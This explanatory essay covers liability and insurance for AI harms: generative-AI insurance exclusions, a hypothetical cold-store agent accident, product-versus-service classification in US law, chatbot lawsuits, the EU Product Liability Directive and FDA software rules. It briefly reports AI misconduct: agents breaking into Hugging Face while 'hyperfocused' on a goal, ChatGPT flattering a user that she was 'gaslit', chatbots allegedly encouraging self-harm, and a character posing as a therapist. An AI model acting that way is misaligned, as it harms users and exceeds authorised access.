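NotPetya disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck and interrupted production and research. Merck put its loss at around $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. The policies covered every risk they did not exclude and extended to the destruction of data and software, so the insurers could not simply argue that computer files are not property. They relied instead on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government, because the United States and its allies had blamed the Russian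 military for NotPetya.

Merck won in a New Jersey trial court in December 2021. The Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court upheld the decision in May 2023, reasoning that the exclusion concerned military action and did not cover an attack that spread through civilian accounting software. Some insurers had settled by then. The rest, with roughly $700 million still in dispute, appealed to the New Jersey Supreme Court. They settled in January 2024, shortly before the hearing, so the court never ruled on the exclusion. The terms are confidential, and the public does not know how much of the $1.4 billion Merck recovered.

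Before the courts had ruled, Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate insurers do business, required every policy to make clear whether it covers losses from a cyber event. It set out this requirement in Market Bulletin Y5258, issued in July 2019. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the requirement first applied to insurance for damage to the policyholder's own property, then to liability insurance and some of the cover that insurers buy from one another.

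Insurers could comply with the bulletin by either granting cover or excluding it, and exclusion was easier for a property insurer with no way to price cyberattacks. The clarity helped customers, since a company that reads an exclusion can look for other insurance before an accident. But policyholders now clearly had to bear some losses that an insurer might once have paid, perhaps after a lawsuit. In 2022 Lloyd's went further with cyber insurance itself, telling its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks serious enough to impair a country's ability to function.

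### Exclusions for generative AI

AI has followed the same course, only faster. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how insurers at first paid for AI losses under ordinary policies because nothing in the wording ruled them out. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its parent company, Verisk, summarised three of them for Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

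- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copying in advertisements.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. A business with this form would still have cover if its AI system hurt someone.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from insurance for products and finished work. It matters to a manufacturer whose product injures a customer, or to a builder whose wall falls down a year after the job.

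All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons paraphrases the definition as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. An agent built on a language model probably fits, even if it only writes commands to a fan. A simpler program that learns to predict room temperature and adjusts a valve might not. Some exclusions in other kinds of policy are broader. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes one by the insurer Berkley, for professional liability and for claims against directors. It applies to any machine-based system whose inferences "can influence physical or virtual environments", which would include the temperature program.

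Insurers worry most that thousands of customers could have the same accident. A burst pipe in one building doesn't make a burst next door more likely, but if a model provider releases a faulty update, every business that uses the model may have trouble on the same morning. An executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Some insurers therefore exclude AI failures that hit many customers at once. Under such an exclusion, the four hundred breweries that rent the same agent could have no cover if it caused accidents at many of them at the same time.

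It is hard to tell how many policies contain the new exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings for generative AI exclusions with state regulators by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. But a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, and doesn't show how often the insurer adds it to policies. An insurer that files in thirty states may also be counted thirty times. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Jergler that how widely insurers use the exclusions may stay unclear until customers renew their policies.

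#### What new cover is on sale

While liability insurers were adding exclusions, leading cyber insurers were adding clauses to confirm that they cover some losses involving AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes clauses under which a security failure still counts as one if AI caused it, and a fraudulent transfer still counts as fraud if the voice on the phone was synthetic. These clauses help a company whose attacker uses AI, but they may do much less for a company whose own AI agent makes a mistake. A policy with a $5 million limit also might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

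Some insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re's aiSure, available since 2018, backs a developer's guarantee that its system will reach an agreed standard. The start-up Armilla offers a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that covers losses and legal claims when an AI system works much worse than expected. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, describes such products as early-stage and not yet widely used. It also mentions captives, which are insurers that businesses set up to cover themselves. A captive helps a large group set money aside, but the group still bears the loss.

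When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, small American businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces the coverage that the AI exclusions remove. Businesses can sometimes buy from non-admitted insurers, but if such an insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally won't pay their claims.

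#### How much AI is enough?

Suppose a roofer asks a chatbot how many screws a metal roof needs. The number is too low, the roofer doesn't notice, and in the first gale a panel comes off and dents a neighbour's van. The insurer and the roofer will disagree about whether the damage arose out of generative AI. The insurer will point out that the panel would have held if the chatbot had been right. The roofer will reply that a person chose to rely on the number, bought the screws and put them in, and that roofers made the same mistake before chatbots existed.

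Insurers and policyholders both have some law to rely on. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so a fairly loose causal link is enough and AI need not be the main cause. Rosanes therefore warns contractors that a single AI estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could bring a later claim within the exclusion. But Jones Day, which writes from the policyholder's side, stresses that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, and expect insurers to draft them clearly. If the chatbot's number was right and an apprentice skipped a row of screws, even a broad reading shouldn't help the insurer much. Cases like the roofer's, where AI made a mistake that a careful person would have caught, are harder.

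Who pays may depend a lot on how the injured person's lawyer describes the accident. Fenwick calls this "classification risk". In the United States, the allegations in a lawsuit usually determine whether an insurer has to defend its customer. The neighbour can allege that the roofer used too few screws and leave out the chatbot. This makes an insurer more likely to pay, but it gives everyone involved a reason not to ask where the number of screws came from.

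### An agent shuts down a cold store

Suppose a company keeps its own frozen fish in a cold store, and an AI agent built on a language model runs the refrigeration overnight. One Saturday the agent misreads a normal pressure reading as a leak and stops the compressors. It then restarts them several times in the wrong order, and liquid refrigerant gets into the cylinders and breaks them. By Monday the company has lost $3 million of fish and faces $1 million of repairs. It will lose $1.5 million of business before it can reopen. A visiting electrician also slipped on the meltwater and has a claim for $0.5 million. The total is $6 million.

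The company has four policies. Its property insurance covers machinery breakdown and refrigerated stock, but has a cyber exclusion like LMA 5400. Its general liability insurance has CG 40 47 attached. Its cyber policy covers lost income when someone breaks into its systems. It also has professional liability insurance, because it sometimes advises other warehouses. For simplicity, we assume that the limits are high enough and there are no deductibles.

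The company owns the fish and the compressors, so it would claim on its property insurance first. But the exclusion applies because the agent made an error in operating a computer system and nothing caught fire. The cyber policy doesn't cover physical damage, which includes thawed fish. The other two policies cover only claims by other people, and nobody else owned the fish, so $4 million goes unpaid.

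The property insurer covers lost business only if it results from damage that the policy covers, so the $1.5 million claim fails along with the claim for the fish. The cyber policy covers lost income, but there was no break-in to trigger a claim. Infosecurity Magazine identifies the same difficulty in the PocketOS case, where the agent had valid credentials, so the usual trigger for a cyber claim may have been missing.

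The electrician's claim would normally be simple, because general liability insurance covers visitors who slip on wet floors. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can argue that the claim is excluded because generative AI caused the wet floor. The cyber and professional policies exclude bodily injury, and the property policy does not cover injuries to people.

If that argument succeeds, the four insurers pay nothing at all. The result would be very different if the compressors had stopped for another reason:

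| Loss | A worn bearing fails | A hacker stops the compressors | The company's AI agent stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled stock, $3m | Property insurer pays | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Repairs, $1m | Property insurer pays | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Lost business, $1.5m | Property insurer pays | Cyber insurer pays | Unpaid |
| Electrician's injury, $0.5m | Liability insurer pays | Liability insurer pays | Unpaid |
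| **Total unpaid** | **$0** | **$4m** | **$6m** |

The column for the hacker slightly overstates how likely insurers are to pay. A cyber insurer might object that the company lost business because its compressors broke, which is physical damage. If the hacker used an AI-generated script, the liability insurer might even try to invoke CG 40 47, since the summaries of the form do not limit it to the policyholder's own AI.

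The unpaid amount depends on the company's policies and how courts read them. If a court decides that the electrician's injury arose out of a wet floor and not out of AI, the liability insurer pays and the unpaid amount falls from $6 million to $5.5 million. It falls further, to $5 million, if the company has one of the cyber policies that cover accidental system failures, with a $500,000 cap on AI losses. The property policy's cyber exclusion makes the biggest difference. Without it, the property insurer would pay for the fish, the repairs and the lost business, and only the injury would be in doubt. The new AI exclusion therefore affects $0.5 million of the $6 million. The rest depends on the cyber exclusion, a type of clause that insurers adopted years earlier with hackers and computer failures in mind.

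Someone may still be responsible for a loss that insurance doesn't cover. The company chose the agent and let it control the compressors, so it has a strong reason to prevent a repeat if it has to pay for its own fish. It may also have a claim against the agent's developer, depending on their contract.

The electrician is in a worse position. The company still owes compensation if it was careless, whether or not an insurer covers the claim, but the same accident has just cost it $5.5 million, and it may not survive or have the money to pay. An electrician who works for a contracting firm can usually claim on that firm's insurance for injured workers, which most American states make compulsory, but a self-employed electrician may get nothing.

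Insurance also affects how much anyone finds out. An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies, so somebody will look at the agent's records. But the insurer only has to show that the agent stopped the compressors, and can close the file without learning why the agent registered a leak. Public authorities may not learn why either. If the electrician spends a night in hospital, an employer has to notify the workplace regulator, but a self-employed electrician has no employer to do it. The company might tell CISA that nothing happened "without lawful authority", since it had authorised the agent to run the compressors. An insurer that had to pay for the fish would have more reason to investigate the cause, because it probably insures other cold stores that use the same agent.

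## Is an AI system judged as a product, a service or a professional?

An injured person whom no insurer will pay has to sue someone, and what that person must prove depends on how the court classifies the AI system. Suppose a homeowner who wants to join her kitchen and dining room sends two photographs to an AI building adviser, which costs her $20 a month, and asks whether the wall between the rooms supports anything. The adviser answers that the wall is only a partition. The wall actually holds up the floor above, and when she takes it down, part of the ceiling falls and breaks her arm.

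If a court treats an AI system that gives advice as a product, like a ladder, its maker may be strictly liable, but if the court treats it as a service, the company is liable only if it was careless. A court would judge a structural engineer who gave the same advice by the standard of the profession.

The label also affects who has to prevent and investigate such accidents. Engineers must qualify for a licence before they advise the public, and a licensing board investigates complaints. Someone who sells engineering advice without a licence may be breaking the law even if the advice is right. Regulators can order the recall of a dangerous ladder, but many ordinary services have no comparable oversight.

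### Why software was neither a product nor a professional

Product liability law developed around tangible goods, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. Software that injured someone was usually running a machine, so the victim could sue the machine's maker. Office software failures usually cost a business money, and the business relied on its contract. Courts therefore seldom had to decide how to classify software on its own. They have typically seen it as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal.

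American courts also generally keep information out of product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. Other courts had classed aeronautical charts as products, but the judges distinguished these from the book because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might belong with the charts. The AI building adviser resembles a book in that the homeowner reads its answer, but it also resembles a chart because she asked about her own wall and acted on the answer directly.

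Courts have mostly declined to treat programmers as professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company whose new computer system never worked properly asked a federal court in New Jersey to recognise "computer malpractice". The judge refused, reasoning that an activity does not deserve greater liability just because it is technically complex. Programmers generally need no licence or prescribed training and answer to no disciplinary body. An American licensing exam for software engineers ran from 2013 to 2019 and attracted fewer than a hundred candidates.

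### When the victim loses only money

The economic loss rule stops many people who have lost only money from recovering it in tort. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines broke down on four supertankers, and the companies chartering the ships sued the turbines' maker for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected the product liability claims because the turbines had damaged only themselves. A commercial buyer can protect itself against such losses by bargaining for a warranty. Without a rule like this, a maker might also owe money to everyone who lost income because its product failed, including the refineries waiting for the oil.

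Suppose the homeowner also asked whether her new porch needed a permit. The adviser wrongly said no, and the city made her tear the porch down, which cost her $30,000. The mistake injured nobody, so a product claim would very likely fail.

The rule has exceptions that favour people who relied on professionals. A client can usually sue a lawyer or an accountant over a purely financial loss, since protecting the client's money is often the reason for hiring one. Many states also allow claims against a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide someone else's transactions. Someone harmed by an AI system's bad advice about money, contracts or permits may therefore have a better claim if the system is treated as a professional than as a product, even though product liability sounds stricter.

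Some non-physical harms have their own torts. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck has to prove the elements of defamation, and whether the AI is a product makes little difference.

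### What American courts have decided so far

The leading ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, dates from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the product liability claims, arguing that the app was a service. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim.

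The judge held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design. She objected that it did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, lacked ways to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms. One precedent was a Florida case in which a pedestrian blamed a crash on the design of Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. Garcia also objected to things the characters had said to her son, including sexual remarks, but courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products.

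Garcia's negligence claim could also proceed, because the company had released something that created a foreseeable risk, and the company could control that risk. The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, but the judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

This division is difficult to apply to advice. The homeowner's complaint is that the answer was wrong, which sounds like a complaint about content. Her lawyer would say that the company designed its adviser to judge walls from photographs without asking for an inspection. A good lawyer can redescribe many wrong answers as design defects, and the judge in *Garcia* accepted a similar link, reasoning that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible. If every court did the same, the rule that information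 is not a product would have little effect.

Garcia's case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

Other judges have been less receptive. In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed parents' product claims against YouTube and TikTok. The law firm Dechert explains that the parents had not clearly identified a product or a defect, and that the judge did not think product liability law governed how the platforms moderate content. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reports that a suit blaming Google's Gemini chatbot for a man's suicide was later assigned to the same judge. In a May 2026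 motion, Google argued that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits that accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions or encouraging self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight suits described in the motion for coordination concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In Florida, victims of a 2025 university shooting have brought three more suits. OpenAI answered those by arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's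 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Plaintiffs can win without establishing that a system is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, with many claims similar to those they had recently settled with Meta. State consumer-protection laws generally apply to misleading sales of both goods and services, so such cases depend less on whether a chatbot is a good or a service.

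### Can a chatbot practise law without a licence?

American states restrict legal work to licensed lawyers, but people may represent themselves, and they increasingly use AI to do so. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without a lawyer.

The insurer Nippon Life blames OpenAI for litigation that a woman pursued with ChatGPT's help. She had settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it because she had signed a release. According to Nippon, she showed the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed that she was. She fired her lawyer and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings included one invented citation. *OpenAI Sued for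 Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In October 2026 the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

Illinois has two relevant statutes. One, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law. The other, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on the older one. Kalish writes that a friend who drafted the same filings would clearly have broken the older statute, but both sides agree that ChatGPT is not a person.

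OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It also argues that a program that predicts the next word cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon replies that OpenAI is the defendant, and that under traditional product liability law a company is responsible for its tool. Nippon has also pointed out that OpenAI, in its account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to benefit from two incompatible positions.

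OpenAI's arguments in Illinois and Florida answer different claims, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But if courts accepted both, ChatGPT would be a tool under licensing law and would not be a product under strict liability law. Someone who followed its bad advice would usually have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Nippon is an odd plaintiff for a licensing case because it was never ChatGPT's client. When the Illinois Supreme Court applied the older statute in 1841, it said the restriction protected litigants from the ignorance of "pretenders", but Nippon was opposing the litigant who used ChatGPT. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the real fault lies in the product's design, since OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to refuse requests that cross from legal information into legal practice. That describes the problem well, but the economic loss rule would probably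 be an obstacle to a product claim because Nippon's loss is mostly legal costs.

A lawsuit from October 2026 treats ChatGPT as both a product and a professional. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they argue ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The suit also includes product liability claims, and no court has tested whether the change in medication contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

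#### Laws against posing as a clinician

One of the characters in Garcia's case presented itself as a licensed therapist. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 489, has prohibited developers and deployers from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the AI's replies, that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The state's licensing boards can act against violations, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. But the statute targets false impressions, so a chatbot that makes clear it is a machine can still discuss a user's depression.

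Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, so whether it covers a chatbot may depend largely on what the company calls it.

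Both laws require someone to prevent harm and let a public body investigate, but fines go to the state and do not compensate patients. A violation may still help in a separate lawsuit. In many states, breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence towards the people it protects, and the judge in *Garcia* allowed a claim of this type under a different Florida law. New York legislators have considered a bill that would let people sue directly if they are harmed by a chatbot posing as a licensed professional.

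### What the homeowner would have to prove

An American court could now analyse the fallen ceiling in any of three ways:

| Label | What she must prove, besides her loss and its cause | Broken arm | Lost porch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The adviser's design or warnings were defective | Possible claim | Generally no claim |
| Service | The company was careless in building, testing or running the adviser | Possible claim | Usually no claim, with exceptions for careless information |
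| Professional | A competent professional would not have given that answer | Possible claim | Usually a possible claim |

**If the adviser is a product**, she has to identify a flaw in its design, because one wrong answer does not by itself make it defective. In many states she also has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. For example, the company could have made the adviser ask which way the floor joists run, or refuse to judge walls from photographs. Frankfurt Kurnit expects similar arguments about AI agents that lack guardrails or take high-stakes actions without human approval. She could also claim that the company failed to warn her about the adviser's limits, though a clear on-screen warning would weaken this claim. To prove a design flaw, she would usually need documents from the company and an expert who understands them.

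**If the adviser is judged as a service**, the court looks at the conduct of the people who made it rather than at the adviser itself. They may have been careless if, for example, they never tested it on structural questions or ignored earlier complaints about walls. If they tested it well and responded promptly to complaints, she may lose. She doesn't always need to know what happened inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances alone, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. A wrong answer about a wall is weaker evidence of fault, since even a careful company's adviser will sometimes make mistakes.

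The first two routes are more similar than they sound, since American courts mostly ask whether a design was reasonable. This supports Ryan Calo's prediction that strict liability for makers of useful AI is unlikely. *Garcia* is consistent with that prediction, since the court called an app a product without making the company liable for every harmful conversation. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

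**As a professional**, the adviser would face a simpler test. A structural engineer would testify that no competent engineer would clear a wall based on two photographs, and the homeowner would need no evidence about the model or its training. She would still have to show that the answer caused the accident, and the company could argue that she was careless too. Her biggest problem is that courts apply this standard to people who practise a profession, and an AI company may deny that it practises one.

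#### Should AI meet a professional's standard?

*Brown v. Shyne* (1926) supports the homeowner. A patient said that a chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine had left her paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not itself prove carelessness, a rule the state later changed by statute. But the court also held that the chiropractor had to show a doctor's skill because he had taken on a doctor's work. By the same reasoning, a company that sells engineering advice should meet an engineer's standard. Otherwise a firm could replace its engineers with software and face a lower standard for the same advice.

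An engineer, though, takes on one client at a time, can visit the house, and charges enough to pay for insurance. A company that charges $20 a month can do none of this, and might respond by refusing to answer any questions about walls. People who can afford an engineer would lose little, but others might knock down the wall without asking anyone.

It's also unclear whether a court should judge each answer separately or compare overall records. Suppose the AI adviser and a group of engineers each answer 100,000 questions. The adviser gives 100 dangerous answers that no careful engineer would give, and the engineers, when careless, give 300. If courts judge each answer separately, the company owes compensation to 100 people. If they ask whether the adviser is at least as careful as engineers overall, the company owes nothing. Courts do not excuse an engineer's careless answer because of a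 good record, so consistency favours judging each answer separately. The company would then compensate the adviser's victims even though the adviser is safer than the engineers.

Congress could settle the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products under federal law. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

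### Software becomes a product in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A company that rents out its software can no longer avoid strict liability by calling it a service. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

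The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, though a substantial update may make an old AI system count as a new product. The driver whom the AI agent injured at the brewery probably has no product claim in England, but could have one in Belgium against the agent's developer.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for professional purposes. In the cold-store accident, the electrician could claim, but the company could not claim for its fish. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count on their own, so the directive would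 not cover the homeowner's porch either.

#### Help with proof

The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts may consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Because the developer usually holds the evidence, the directive helps claimants in several ways:

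- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
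- If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The last one matters most for AI, since a claimant may be unable to explain why a model produced a given answer even with every document in hand. Disclosure also gives someone a limited duty to explain what happened, but only after a victim has sued, and the company may settle before the court orders anything. (The directive also sets an order of defendants for when the maker is outside the EU, and gives a defence to makers who never put the product on the market.)

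#### Is an answer a product?

The EU's Court of Justice decided a case similar to that of the mushroom book in *VI v KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that wrong advice in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product.

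A company sued over its AI building adviser would presumably rely on this. The homeowner's lawyer would answer that the horseradish advice had nothing to do with the paper and ink, whereas the adviser's purpose is to produce answers. Her argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of the harm they are likely to do. The Court has not yet considered the question.

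She also depends on her own government, because a directive binds member states and each has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany, for example, published a draft in September 2025 to replace its 1989 act. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state. Governments have little freedom to change the substance, but in some cases they can decide whether to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

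#### The directive that never arrived

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

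The withdrawal matters most for harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent wrongly cancels a small shop's Christmas orders, and the shop loses $20,000 in sales. The shop is a company, its loss is purely financial, and the mistake may lie in how the wholesaler set up the agent. If no contract covers the loss, the shop has to prove fault under national law, without the new help with evidence. The rules differ among the 27 member states, and some allow compensation for purely financial loss much more readily than others.

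Some European legislators want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that members of the European Parliament including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, but the shop could not sue under that Act.

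## When is medical software a device, and when does it practise medicine?

No regulator was responsible for the AI building adviser, but American medicine has two kinds of regulator. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices such as pacemakers. State boards license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and can suspend those who practise badly. The FDA generally leaves treatment decisions to doctors, who may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the agency never reviewed. Medical boards have no power over how a company designs a pacemaker.

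Software that diagnoses or prescribes by itself does both jobs. Both regulators could claim it, or each could leave it to the other.

The maker of a device has to follow quality rules, often needs the FDA's permission to sell, and must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. A doctor has to pass exams, keep a licence and answer complaints. A company whose software falls into neither category has none of these duties, and patients have to rely on the general law of negligence and product liability.

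### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Earlier models had hardware safeguards that stopped the beam if the settings were wrong. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

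At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made in that time. The machine then fired a beam of X-ray strength without the parts that should have weakened it. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose, while the screen showed only "Malfunction 54".

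The Therac-25 was clearly a medical device, and AECL had a clear duty to make it safe, but the system for investigating accidents was weak. AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have overdosed anyone. Manufacturers had to report injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not. After a second accident in Tyler in April 1986, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out which keystrokes triggered the fault and reproduced it. The FDA declared the machine defective in May, but a different software error fatally injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. In 1990 Congress required hospitals, too, to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

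### How software leaves the device category

These reporting duties apply only to devices. In American law, a device is roughly a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016 Congress took several types of software out of that definition, including some "clinical decision support", which helps health professionals choose a test or treatment. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

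1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

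The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software for critical, urgent decisions is a device because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device.

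The criteria therefore depend partly on what a person will do with the output. A very capable program can avoid being classed as a device if a doctor is meant to check its results, while a crude app that measures moles in photographs counts as one.

#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They say the biggest change was to the criterion on recommendations. Under the 2022 version, software was a device if it gave a doctor one answer rather than a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease. As National Law Review notes, the FDA formally defended its 2022 position in January 2025 and loosened parts of it a year later.

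The FDA still says software fails this criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or directs a treatment. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted trouble in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

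Gonzalez and Newberger find it odd that the FDA did not read the criterion more broadly, though its approach lets it change its mind later. Meanwhile, such a program is legally a device, but nobody will make its maker follow the rules for device makers. The FDA also now expects less detail about how the software works, which helps companies protect trade secrets but gives the doctor less to review.

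#### The wellness exclusion

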